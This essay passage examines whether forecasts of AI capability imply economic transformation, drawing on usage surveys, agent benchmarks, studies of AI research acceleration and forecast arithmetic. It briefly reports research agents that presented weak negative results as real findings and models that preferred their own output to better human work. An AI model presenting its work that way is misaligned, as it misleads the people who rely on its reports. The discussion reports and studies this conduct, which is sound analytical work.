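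New features seem to have changed how people use Anthropic's chatbot outside programming. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sorted about a million conversations by the kind of work involved. After Anthropic added web search in March 2025, searching databases and other electronic sources grew from 0.03% of use to 0.49%. Internet-based research grew from 0.003% to 0.27% after a research feature came out in April. These shares are tiny, and Anthropic also released a better model during those months. But these tasks grew so much faster than others that the new features are the most likely cause, since a chatbot without internet access can't search the web, however good its model is.

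Customers also strongly prefer better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how demand for each version of a model depends on its ability. In one comparison of 93 versions, a version one standard deviation more capable attracted roughly six times the demand, with a margin of error from about 2.5 to 16 times. Because rivals kept improving, a version that stayed the same would lose about 90% of its share within a year. This is good evidence that users notice improvement, but it doesn't show whether they found new uses for the better models or just used them for the same tasks.

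### The capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) argues that better models are not enough, because the largest economic gains from general-purpose technologies come from everyday use and not from invention alone. It defines *capability overhang* as the gap between what AI tools can do and how the typical person uses them, and says the gap is growing.

OpenAI compared people on the same $20-a-month plan by counting the reasoning tokens they used, which are the text a model produces while it works on a problem before it answers. A "power user", at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many as the median user. Among more than 70 countries, people in the leading ones used three times as many as people in the lagging ones. Even among people who used OpenAI's product for large companies every month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning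 and 12% had never used search.

These figures are a poor measure of the gap as defined, because they compare users with each other rather than with what the models can do. Heavy users of nearly anything use it several times as much as typical users, but this doesn't mean that typical users are missing out. Power users used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so more than half of the sevenfold difference would disappear if they sent no more messages than other people. The model can also use more tokens on a hard question it gets wrong than on an easy one it gets right. OpenAI admits the measure is imperfect but thinks it understates the gap, partly because it leaves out the most advanced users.

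OpenAI has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. If the models are already good enough and people have not learned to use them, the remedy is more training and wider access. Half of the document describes what OpenAI offers governments in education, health and other fields. OpenAI also reports that its employees use 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber, which is not surprising because they build the product and don't pay for it.

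The technology analyst Benedict Evans reads the same evidence differently. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it once or twice a week and can't think of a use for it on a normal day. He calls talk of a gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that a large group of customers clearly wants. He also notes that at least 90% of users don't pay.

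Evans is right that the word "overhang" shifts blame from the tool to its users. When most buyers can't think what to do with a tool, we usually blame the tool. His criticism is too strong for ChatGPT as a whole, though, because a product with 800 million weekly users clearly meets some need, even if only a shallow one. The dispute is about whether people will use the same chatbot more deeply once they learn how, or whether somebody has to build them a different product.

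The case of programming supports Evans's argument. For two years, programmers with access to chatbots mostly copied code back and forth between the chatbot and their own files. They began to hand over whole tasks when companies sold them agents that worked inside those files, although better models were part of the reason. Few other occupations have a product like that, which is roughly the layer Arnold Kling describes as missing.

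Some evidence supports OpenAI's side too. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in the eight months to August 2025. They suggest users may have learned to trust it, but say better models could also have caused the rise. The next edition of the index, in January 2026, found that people had moved back somewhat towards working with Claude step by step, so delegation doesn't simply increase with time.

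Some of the gap lies in work that neither a lesson nor a better chatbot would do. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP. KPMG chose which of three million documents to include, then connected the assistant to 200,000 pages of records from its past projects. This work is an example of co-invention. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant, but they don't have the records. KPMG reported that coding errors fell by half and that consultants saved about 90 minutes a day. These figures come from the company itself, so they are probably among the better results.

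### How widely and how deeply people use AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Such figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a study that Castellacci cites, 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% said they used it in any business function. If a newer survey asks the broader question, the change in wording could easily be mistaken for rapid growth.

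Gallup's surveys show that many American employees use AI at work, but far fewer use it regularly. About 20% used it at least a few times a year in 2023, 40% did in 2025, and 53% did in the third quarter of 2026. Only 16% used it every day in that quarter, though this was twice the share in mid-2025. Somebody who thinks that improvement drives use can cite this doubling, while a sceptic can reply that five out of six employees still did not use AI daily almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

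Price doesn't seem to be what limits businesses' use of AI. Appel and colleagues looked at companies that connect their own software to Claude and pay for each use. The companies' most common tasks tended to cost more than the others, and demand responded only weakly to price. The researchers think that the model's ability and the value of the task matter more, and that some firms will first have to spend money on organising their data. This fits poorly with Sam Altman's argument that falling prices lead to much more use. But these companies were mostly early adopters with valuable tasks, and price may matter more to firms that had not yet started using AI.

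In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same share as the year before, even though the models had improved enormously. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for the sceptics, because the share should have risen if better models were all that companies needed. But McKinsey asked only whether there was any effect, so a company whose gain rose from 0.5% of profit to 5% would count the same in both years.

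Both sides also cite productivity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth was faster than the 1.49% a year from 1973 to 1995 but slower than the 2.70% a year in the late 1990s. It was at the low end of the range for the past two years, so growth did not speed up as more people began using AI daily.

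An effect of the likely size would be hard to see in any case. In a survey from late 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their hours on average. Across all workers, including those who did not use it, the saving was 1.4% of hours, which they estimated could raise productivity by about 1.1%. That is roughly half a percentage point a year over the two years between ChatGPT's release and the survey. Productivity growth often changes by more than that for other reasons, and time saved would not appear in the statistics if workers spent it on longer breaks. Firms that are still reorganising may even look less productive for a while, as the J-curve implies. The gain should be larger by now, with twice as many daily users and much better models, but we can't tell from the 2.1% figure whether it is.

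## Whether AI needs people to invent uses for it

According to step 4 of the argument, AI's large effects, like a chip's, depend on uses that people have yet to find. But an AI system, unlike a chip, might look for its own uses. It can read about a company's problems, write a program to deal with one of them, and check whether the program runs. If AI invents some of its own uses, a forecast of its abilities is partly a forecast of its uses, and step 5 becomes much weaker.

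People make this reply in several ways. Some expect AI to do jobs that already exist, so nobody has to think of a new use. Others expect it to write the applications nobody has written yet. Still others think one use, AI research, would be enough, because much better AI could then develop the other uses.

### AI that fits into existing jobs

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He thought chatbots fell short of this in three ways. They did not know the company they were working for, as a new employee does after a month of reading its documents and messages. They could not join video calls or use ordinary software. And they could not work on one problem for long. By his estimate, a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so several months of work take millions of tokens, while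 GPT-4 could use only a few hundred coherently.

Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to fix these problems by about 2027, perhaps without much better underlying models. He also predicted a "sonic boom" in the economic value of AI. To use the weaker models of the intervening years, companies would have to change how they worked, which is slow, so drop-in AI workers might arrive before they had finished. Those workers would require few such changes, so the economic value of AI would then jump.

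This idea is attractive because a job is a use somebody has already found, and an employer is already paying for it. But it assumes that AI can do the whole job, not just most of its tasks, and that an employer can hand the job over without reorganising. It also assumes that doing existing jobs more cheaply would be enough to transform the economy.

The last assumption may hold for AI even though factory owners who put an electric motor on the old shafts missed most of the motor's value. Power was a small part of a factory's costs, while wages are a large part of most firms' costs. Suppose power makes up 3% of a factory's costs and office work makes up 40% of an insurer's. Halving the cost of power saves the factory 1.5%, while halving the cost of office work saves the insurer 20%. If AI could halve the cost of office work, it would have large effects even if nobody redesigned anything.

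*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests whether AI can do whole pieces of paid work, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. People compare the AI's work with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent in 2025 scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

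The odds of success rose about 27-fold in thirteen months, on work that clients were already paying people to do. This is strong evidence for the view that steady technical improvement drives change. But freelance work suits AI unusually well. The client has already separated the project from the rest of the business, written a brief and collected the files, which is much of what Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to do itself. The client must also still check everything, because the best model fell short on almost three in five projects.

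*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the background they need and use the right tools themselves, and Epoch holds their work to the standard it expects of people. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

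*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports hand-graded results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault if they are supposed to need little supervision.

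A model can average 82% without finishing any task because it gets partial credit for the requirements it meets. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all ten only about 14% of the time. Somebody has to find and fix what is missing in the other 86% of cases. A fairly small improvement could make a big difference, since at 98% per requirement the model would meet all ten about 82% of the time.

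Even a model that can do every task may not replace the worker. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters still expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan knows of no particular ability that explains this, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Radiology is only one occupation, and a heavily regulated one, but it shows how badly forecasters can go wrong if they assume that doing a job's main task well is the same as doing the job.

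In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. But he points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many.

### AI that writes the missing applications

Arnold Kling worried that few people were building applications between the laboratories and the end users. If AI can write software, perhaps it can build those applications. To do so without people, it would have to identify what somebody needs, build it, find out whether it works for them, and get them to use it.

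Building software has become much easier. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had an AI agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but needed human help once, after it forgot where certain credentials were stored, and the researchers consider even that avoidable. They warn app stores to prepare for floods of spam. But the researchers had decided that there should be an app, and agents could publish many apps that nobody opens without finding a new use comparable to the spreadsheet.

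Mollick gave Fable 5.2 more freedom by asking it to create the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, without specifying what that should be. In one attempt, it produced a video with a twist ending, which he thought showed creativity and judgement. So a model can choose what to make, at least once somebody has said what it is for. But Mollick knew his audience and could see within minutes whether the video would impress them, while most new products take far longer to judge.

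In the earlier example, 5,000 independent tinkerers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an important application, were almost certain to find at least one. AI could make 5,000 attempts cheap, but copies of the same model, given similar instructions, may produce similar ideas. If 5,000 copies produce only 50 distinct ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from more than 99% to about 5%. A company could get more variety by using different models or by giving each copy a different group of customers to study.

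The agents would also need to find out what people want, which people often can't say in advance. An agent could learn by watching what users did with a product, as YouTube's founders had to. It could launch a hundred small products, drop the ones nobody used, and improve the rest, which is roughly what start-up investors pay founders to do. But it cannot give customers more time to try new products. If every company releases a hundred times as many, most will get no attention, and the search for uses will speed up by much less than a hundredfold.

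AI may make most applications unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a "ladder of generality" in computing. Programmers once had to work out the logic for every new task. With machine learning they could collect examples instead, and with a language model a user can often just ask. At the top of the ladder, an AI system would do everything people asked without anyone building an application first.

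Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has happened in some fields. A language model makes a translation program almost trivial to write, and AlphaZero learned chess from little more than the rules. They argue that it has not happened where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. They also point out that the systems that choose posts on social media use very general models but still need about a million lines of other code. That example is weaker now than when they wrote it in 2025, because coding agents can write much of that code, although somebody still has to decide what the company wants its users to see.

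One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that software can take over part of the work of finding uses. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then began to choose automatically when to reason, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly credit better product design, and OpenAI's staff thought of the change. But users no longer had to learn which questions needed a reasoning model, because the software made that choice. If the capability overhang consists largely of choices like this one, better products could close much of it quickly.

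### AI research as a use that is enough

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner claims that AI research is the only use people need to find for AI. Once models can do that research, he writes, "that's enough". Millions of automated researchers might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, and the resulting AI could solve whatever problems still prevented full automation. A forecaster who believed this would need to know when AI could improve itself, but not how farmers or lawyers would use it.

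In a 1957 paper, the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing", because plant breeders could use the technique to develop a superior variety for each region. Later economists have called technologies that help people invent things, such as the microscope, *inventions of methods of invention*. Some of these, such as the computer, are also general-purpose technologies.

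Griliches's example also shows that such inventions can still require local work. Breeders had to develop varieties for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected to earn most. Farmers in Iowa were planting hybrid corn widely by the late 1930s, about ten years before those in Alabama. This need for local work is close to what Bresnahan found for co-invention in office computing.

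AI researchers, unlike corn breeders, improve the method of inventing itself. Chip engineers had already done this by using computers to design better chips, which went into better computers, and the result was Moore's law rather than an explosion. The pace of growth depends on how quickly each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose AI help doubles the speed of AI research in a year. If the next doubling takes six months, the next three, and so on, the speed would grow without limit before the end of the second year if nothing else got in the way. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential, as it was for chips. If the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the researchers' speed, each doubling takes longer than the last.

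The parts of research that AI does not speed up matter more as the rest gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast while the other 20 days' worth goes no faster. The project now takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not get it below 20 days. People might spend those 20 days choosing what to study and deciding whether the results mean anything, or waiting for computers to finish the experiments.

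AI research may therefore be enough, as Aschenbrenner claims, if agents can do nearly all of it, a shortage of computing power does not hold them back, and the improved AI can overcome the obstacles in other parts of the economy. There is now a good deal of evidence about what agents can do.

### What agents can do in research

METR measures progress with the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, double about every 3.6 months. In programming and optimisation, models usually match or beat the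 skilled people METR tested.

Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so these tasks are no longer small. But a model that succeeds half the time is most useful when somebody can easily tell whether it has succeeded. METR can check the answers to its new tasks, while a manager who hands over three days of open-ended work may have no answer to check against. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though it is hard to say how much.

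OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how agents performed on tasks its researchers gave them in their normal work. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

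These figures are more relevant than most test scores because the tasks were real. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate can change even if the agents stay the same. Suppose agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers hand over equal numbers of each, the success rate is 50%. If they learn to hand over nine easy tasks for every hard one, it rises to 74%. OpenAI's researchers may equally have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

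METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* addresses the feedback loop more directly. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

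This is the best evidence that AI research has already become the kind of use Aschenbrenner had in mind. But it is also consistent with progress staying exponential or slowing down again, because we can't tell from one doubling how long the next will take. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI likewise notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. It warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

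The clearest failure came on tasks without such answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, extra computing credits and full web access, and was told to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the results. Ordinary conference reviewing would have been a poor test, because when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

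The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had ideas, and proposed directions close to those of the original authors, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach after that, and left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

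The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that AI could already judge research to some extent, but that the agents did not act on those judgments, which better training might fix. A second run on one of the papers, with another company's model and software, failed in much the same ways.

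The study has limits. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models. For now, the study supports the claim that AI's engineering ability has advanced faster than its ability to tell when a question is worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test, and a success would be strong evidence against that claim.

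Mathematics shows how much AI can achieve when answers are easy to check. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three withdrawn manuscripts shared a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, mostly without a person guiding it step by step. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

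This shows that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. But mathematicians had helped choose the problems by stating them and recognising that they mattered. People also already want the solution to a famous problem. Someone who invents a new use for a technology usually has neither a clear statement of the problem nor people waiting for the answer.

The table shows how much of the work people still did in each case.

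| Evidence | Who chose the task | Who or what judged the result | Did an organisation have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Clients who had paid for the work | People comparing it with a professional's | No |
| Epoch AI's own work (Hong) | Epoch's staff | Epoch's staff, by hand | No, these were trials |
| Two unpublished papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | The papers' authors | The same authors | No |
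| METR's time horizons | METR | METR, mostly against checkable answers | No |
| OpenAI's research tasks | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, which estimated the success rate | Yes, researchers had to build agents into daily work |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic's researchers set the goals | METR, from internal data | Yes, in the same way |
| OpenAI's mathematics | OpenAI, from problems people had posed | A proof checker for about 45%, otherwise mathematicians | No |

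People chose the task every time, partly because a tester has to set a task in order to score it. These results therefore cannot show that AI is unable to find its own tasks. A fairer test would give an agent some money and a few months, tell it only to find something that customers will pay for, and compare its profit with that of human founders who had the same budget. Nobody would have to judge the results by hand, because profit would be the score. If agents did as well as good founders, that would be strong evidence against step 4.

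### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would hold even if agents passed such tests. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they divide technological change into invention (new methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption and diffusion, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, however fast AI methods improve. A post on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, illustrates the stages with law firms, and Narayanan's slides list what slows each stage.

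| Stage | Example from law | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new version of a language model | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A legal research tool that uses the model | Models are capable but not reliable enough |
| Adoption and diffusion | Law firms take up the tool in large numbers | People must learn to use it, and organisations, laws and customs must change |

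Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to caution about safety.

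In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

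Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys' figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, and the surveys may have used different questions or reached different doctors. Alexander is right that individuals can get round a slow institution, which helps explain why personal uses of AI spread so fast. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has not changed how the hospital works, and most of the large gains from electric motors and office computers came only after organizations changed how they worked.

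The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement needed more driving on real roads, and that driving was safe only after the previous improvement. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some in 10 or 20 hours. He concludes that progress was slow because AI needs far more data than people do, and he sees no reason why it always will.

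He has a good point about learning, but somebody also has to show that the car is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving car would need to cover 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years, however fast the system learned. A company with 10,000 cars could cover the distance in about seven weeks, but only if regulators let it put that many on the road before it had proof of their safety. Better simulations or other evidence of safety would help too, if regulators accepted them.

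Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on hospitals or car makers adopting AI quickly, because he thinks the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, governments and the armed forces. The laboratories know AI well, face little regulation and already use their own models. The OpenAI and METR figures support him on this. He also accepts that progress will be continuous, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but points out that continuous progress can still be extremely fast. Once the laboratories have superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), he expects them to use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

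The two sides differ most on this question. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie partly outside the AI, and no improvement in its design can remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. This concession is important because an AI system could design a clinical trial that needs fewer patients, or draft the rule change that would permit it, even though a better algorithm cannot itself make a trial shorter. People at the regulator would still have to agree, and evidence about agents' research skills is little help in predicting whether they would.

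In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) pay more attention to AI self-improvement than the earlier essay did. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed.

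Medicine is their main example. Optimists say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that the slow part has always been clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but go on to ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation and how regulators could change their procedures. If people can deliberately remove obstacles like these, the long delays that followed electricity and computers are not a reliable guide to AI. Some of those delays happened because nobody knew what had to change, and reformers can now study what went wrong.

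Such reforms are a kind of invention that AI could help with, but institutions have to accept them. The drop-in worker does not need most of them because it does a job that already exists, which makes it the strongest challenge to step 4 outside the laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have important uses in the meantime. They say in their guide that it is not going to "become a niche like crypto that most people can ignore", and compare it to electricity.

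## What the argument implies for AI forecasts

According to step 5, a forecast of AI capability is not a forecast of transformation. If AI can take over existing jobs, or improve itself until it overcomes most obstacles, transformation may follow capability quickly. But a forecaster still has to estimate how quickly, and many forecasts omit that estimate.

### Three kinds of forecast

A *capability forecast* gives a date by which AI will be able to do something, such as draft a contract as well as a good lawyer. A *use forecast* predicts how many people or firms will have AI do it. An *effect forecast* predicts what will change as a result, such as lawyers' wages or economic growth. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong. For example, law firms could use AI to draft every contract and still charge the same fees.

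People often turn one kind of forecast into another by rewording it. The speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at MIT, extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and concludes that by early 2027 a model should have a 50% chance of doing "a full day's work of intellectual labor". His seven-month doubling time matches an earlier estimate by METR. The forecast was too cautious for METR's mostly software tasks, since public models had passed that length by November 2026. It looks much weaker for intellectual work in general, because even then no model that Epoch AI tested met its employee standard on any task.

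An effect forecast can be repeated without the assumptions it depends on, as happened with GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in March 2025. With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* introduced this figure as the headline among GATE's "bold claims". But Epoch AI's documentation says that GATE's results hold only under the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, call such growth that year extremely unlikely.

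Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* distinguishes between AI being able to do a worker's tasks and AI taking the worker's job. A researcher there listed some of his own tasks and counted one as done only if he would want to use the result. He estimated that AI would be able to do them by early 2029, but added that he did not therefore expect to lose his job by then.

### A chain of probabilities

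Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster sees a 0.8 chance that a capability arrives by a certain date, a 0.7 chance that a major use follows in time, and a 0.5 chance that this use spreads in time to transform the economy. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, so the forecaster can be confident about the capability and still think the transformation unlikely.

The later steps strongly affect the result. If the capability were certain, the result would rise only from 28% to 35%. But suppose AI shortens the later steps by writing the applications itself and fitting into existing jobs. If this raises the chance of a major use to 0.9 and the chance that it spreads to 0.8, the result is about 58% with the same capability forecast. Two people who agree on when AI will reach a given level can therefore disagree widely about its effects.

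Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if the steps are independent, or if the forecaster estimated each number assuming the earlier steps had happened. The steps are unlikely to be independent, because an AI that arrives early and works well is also likely to be good at helping people use it. In the table, the forecaster thinks two scenarios are equally likely.

| Scenario | Capability arrives | Major use follows | Use spreads | All three |
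|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a lot with later steps | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% |
| AI helps little with later steps | 65% | 50% | 20% | 7% |
| Average | 80% | 70% | 50% | 37% |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the chance of all three happening is 37% instead of 28%. Once the capability has arrived, the forecaster should think the helpful scenario more likely and raise the later estimates accordingly.

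The early arrival of a capability could also make its rapid spread less likely. This would happen if governments agreed with the AI Futures Project, which wants AI companies to pause or slow down because it expects extremely capable AI soon.

The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, since five steps with an 80% chance each give a combined chance of only 33%. A single chain of steps covers only one use. If three uses each had a 35% chance of appearing and spreading in time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is about 73%. Multiplying that by an 80% chance of the capability gives an overall chance of 58%.

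### Unforeseen uses can make effects larger or smaller

Step 2 does not imply that AI's effects will come later than the trend suggests, because if nobody can foresee the uses, nobody can know that they will be late. Forecasts of demand for chips have been wrong in both directions. Patrick Haggerty greatly underestimated it in 1964, and Intel's customers overestimated their own demand threefold in 1983.

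Suppose a forecaster expects known uses to raise economic output by 5% in ten years. To account for unforeseen uses and disappointments, he might give a 25% chance to a gain of only 1%, a 50% chance to 5%, and a 25% chance to 15%. The middle estimate is still 5%, but the average rises to 6.5% because unforeseen uses could add more than disappointments could subtract. Harmful uses could extend the range below zero.

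New uses may also come earlier or later than expected. An unforeseen use may come early because it is easier than the ones people are working on. Email between computers only required combining two existing programs, and ChatGPT used a model that OpenAI had already trained. A widely foreseen use may come late, as the videophone did, taking decades longer than its promoters hoped.

This is a problem for confident sceptics as well as for people who extrapolate trends. Narayanan and Kapoor can still expect transformation to take decades, because they rely mainly on the time people need to change organisations, laws and habits. But someone who expects slow change only because the important uses are unknown should allow for a wider range of dates, including some early ones.

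### What current forecasts assume about uses

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast when AI will reach two levels of capability. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, to which they give a 35–65% chance before 2028. They also describe it as AI that "can automate all white-collar work", which is a claim about what AI will be able to do, not a prediction that it will have replaced office workers by then.

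Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate, their full model gives a median arrival date of February 2027.

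These forecasts depend on only one use of AI, which is AI research. The AI Futures Project expects effects outside the laboratories to come through a few eager adopters, including governments and the armed forces. Its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the US Defense Department had just signed AI contracts worth $800 million, which *AI 2027* had forecast for late 2026. The department signed them sooner than a group known for short timelines had predicted, although the contracts do not show how much the armed forces use the products.

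The group also forecasts capability from evidence about how AI is used. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. For the second, they extend the trend in the speed-up minus 1. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that value is 0.5, so one doubling makes them twice as fast and another makes them three times as fast. This measure is closer to real work than a test score, but it only covers programmers at companies that build AI, who may be the easiest people for AI to help.

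In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains a large change in his AI forecast. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives no probabilities for these dates. In an earlier, undated interview with the Limitless Podcast, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%.

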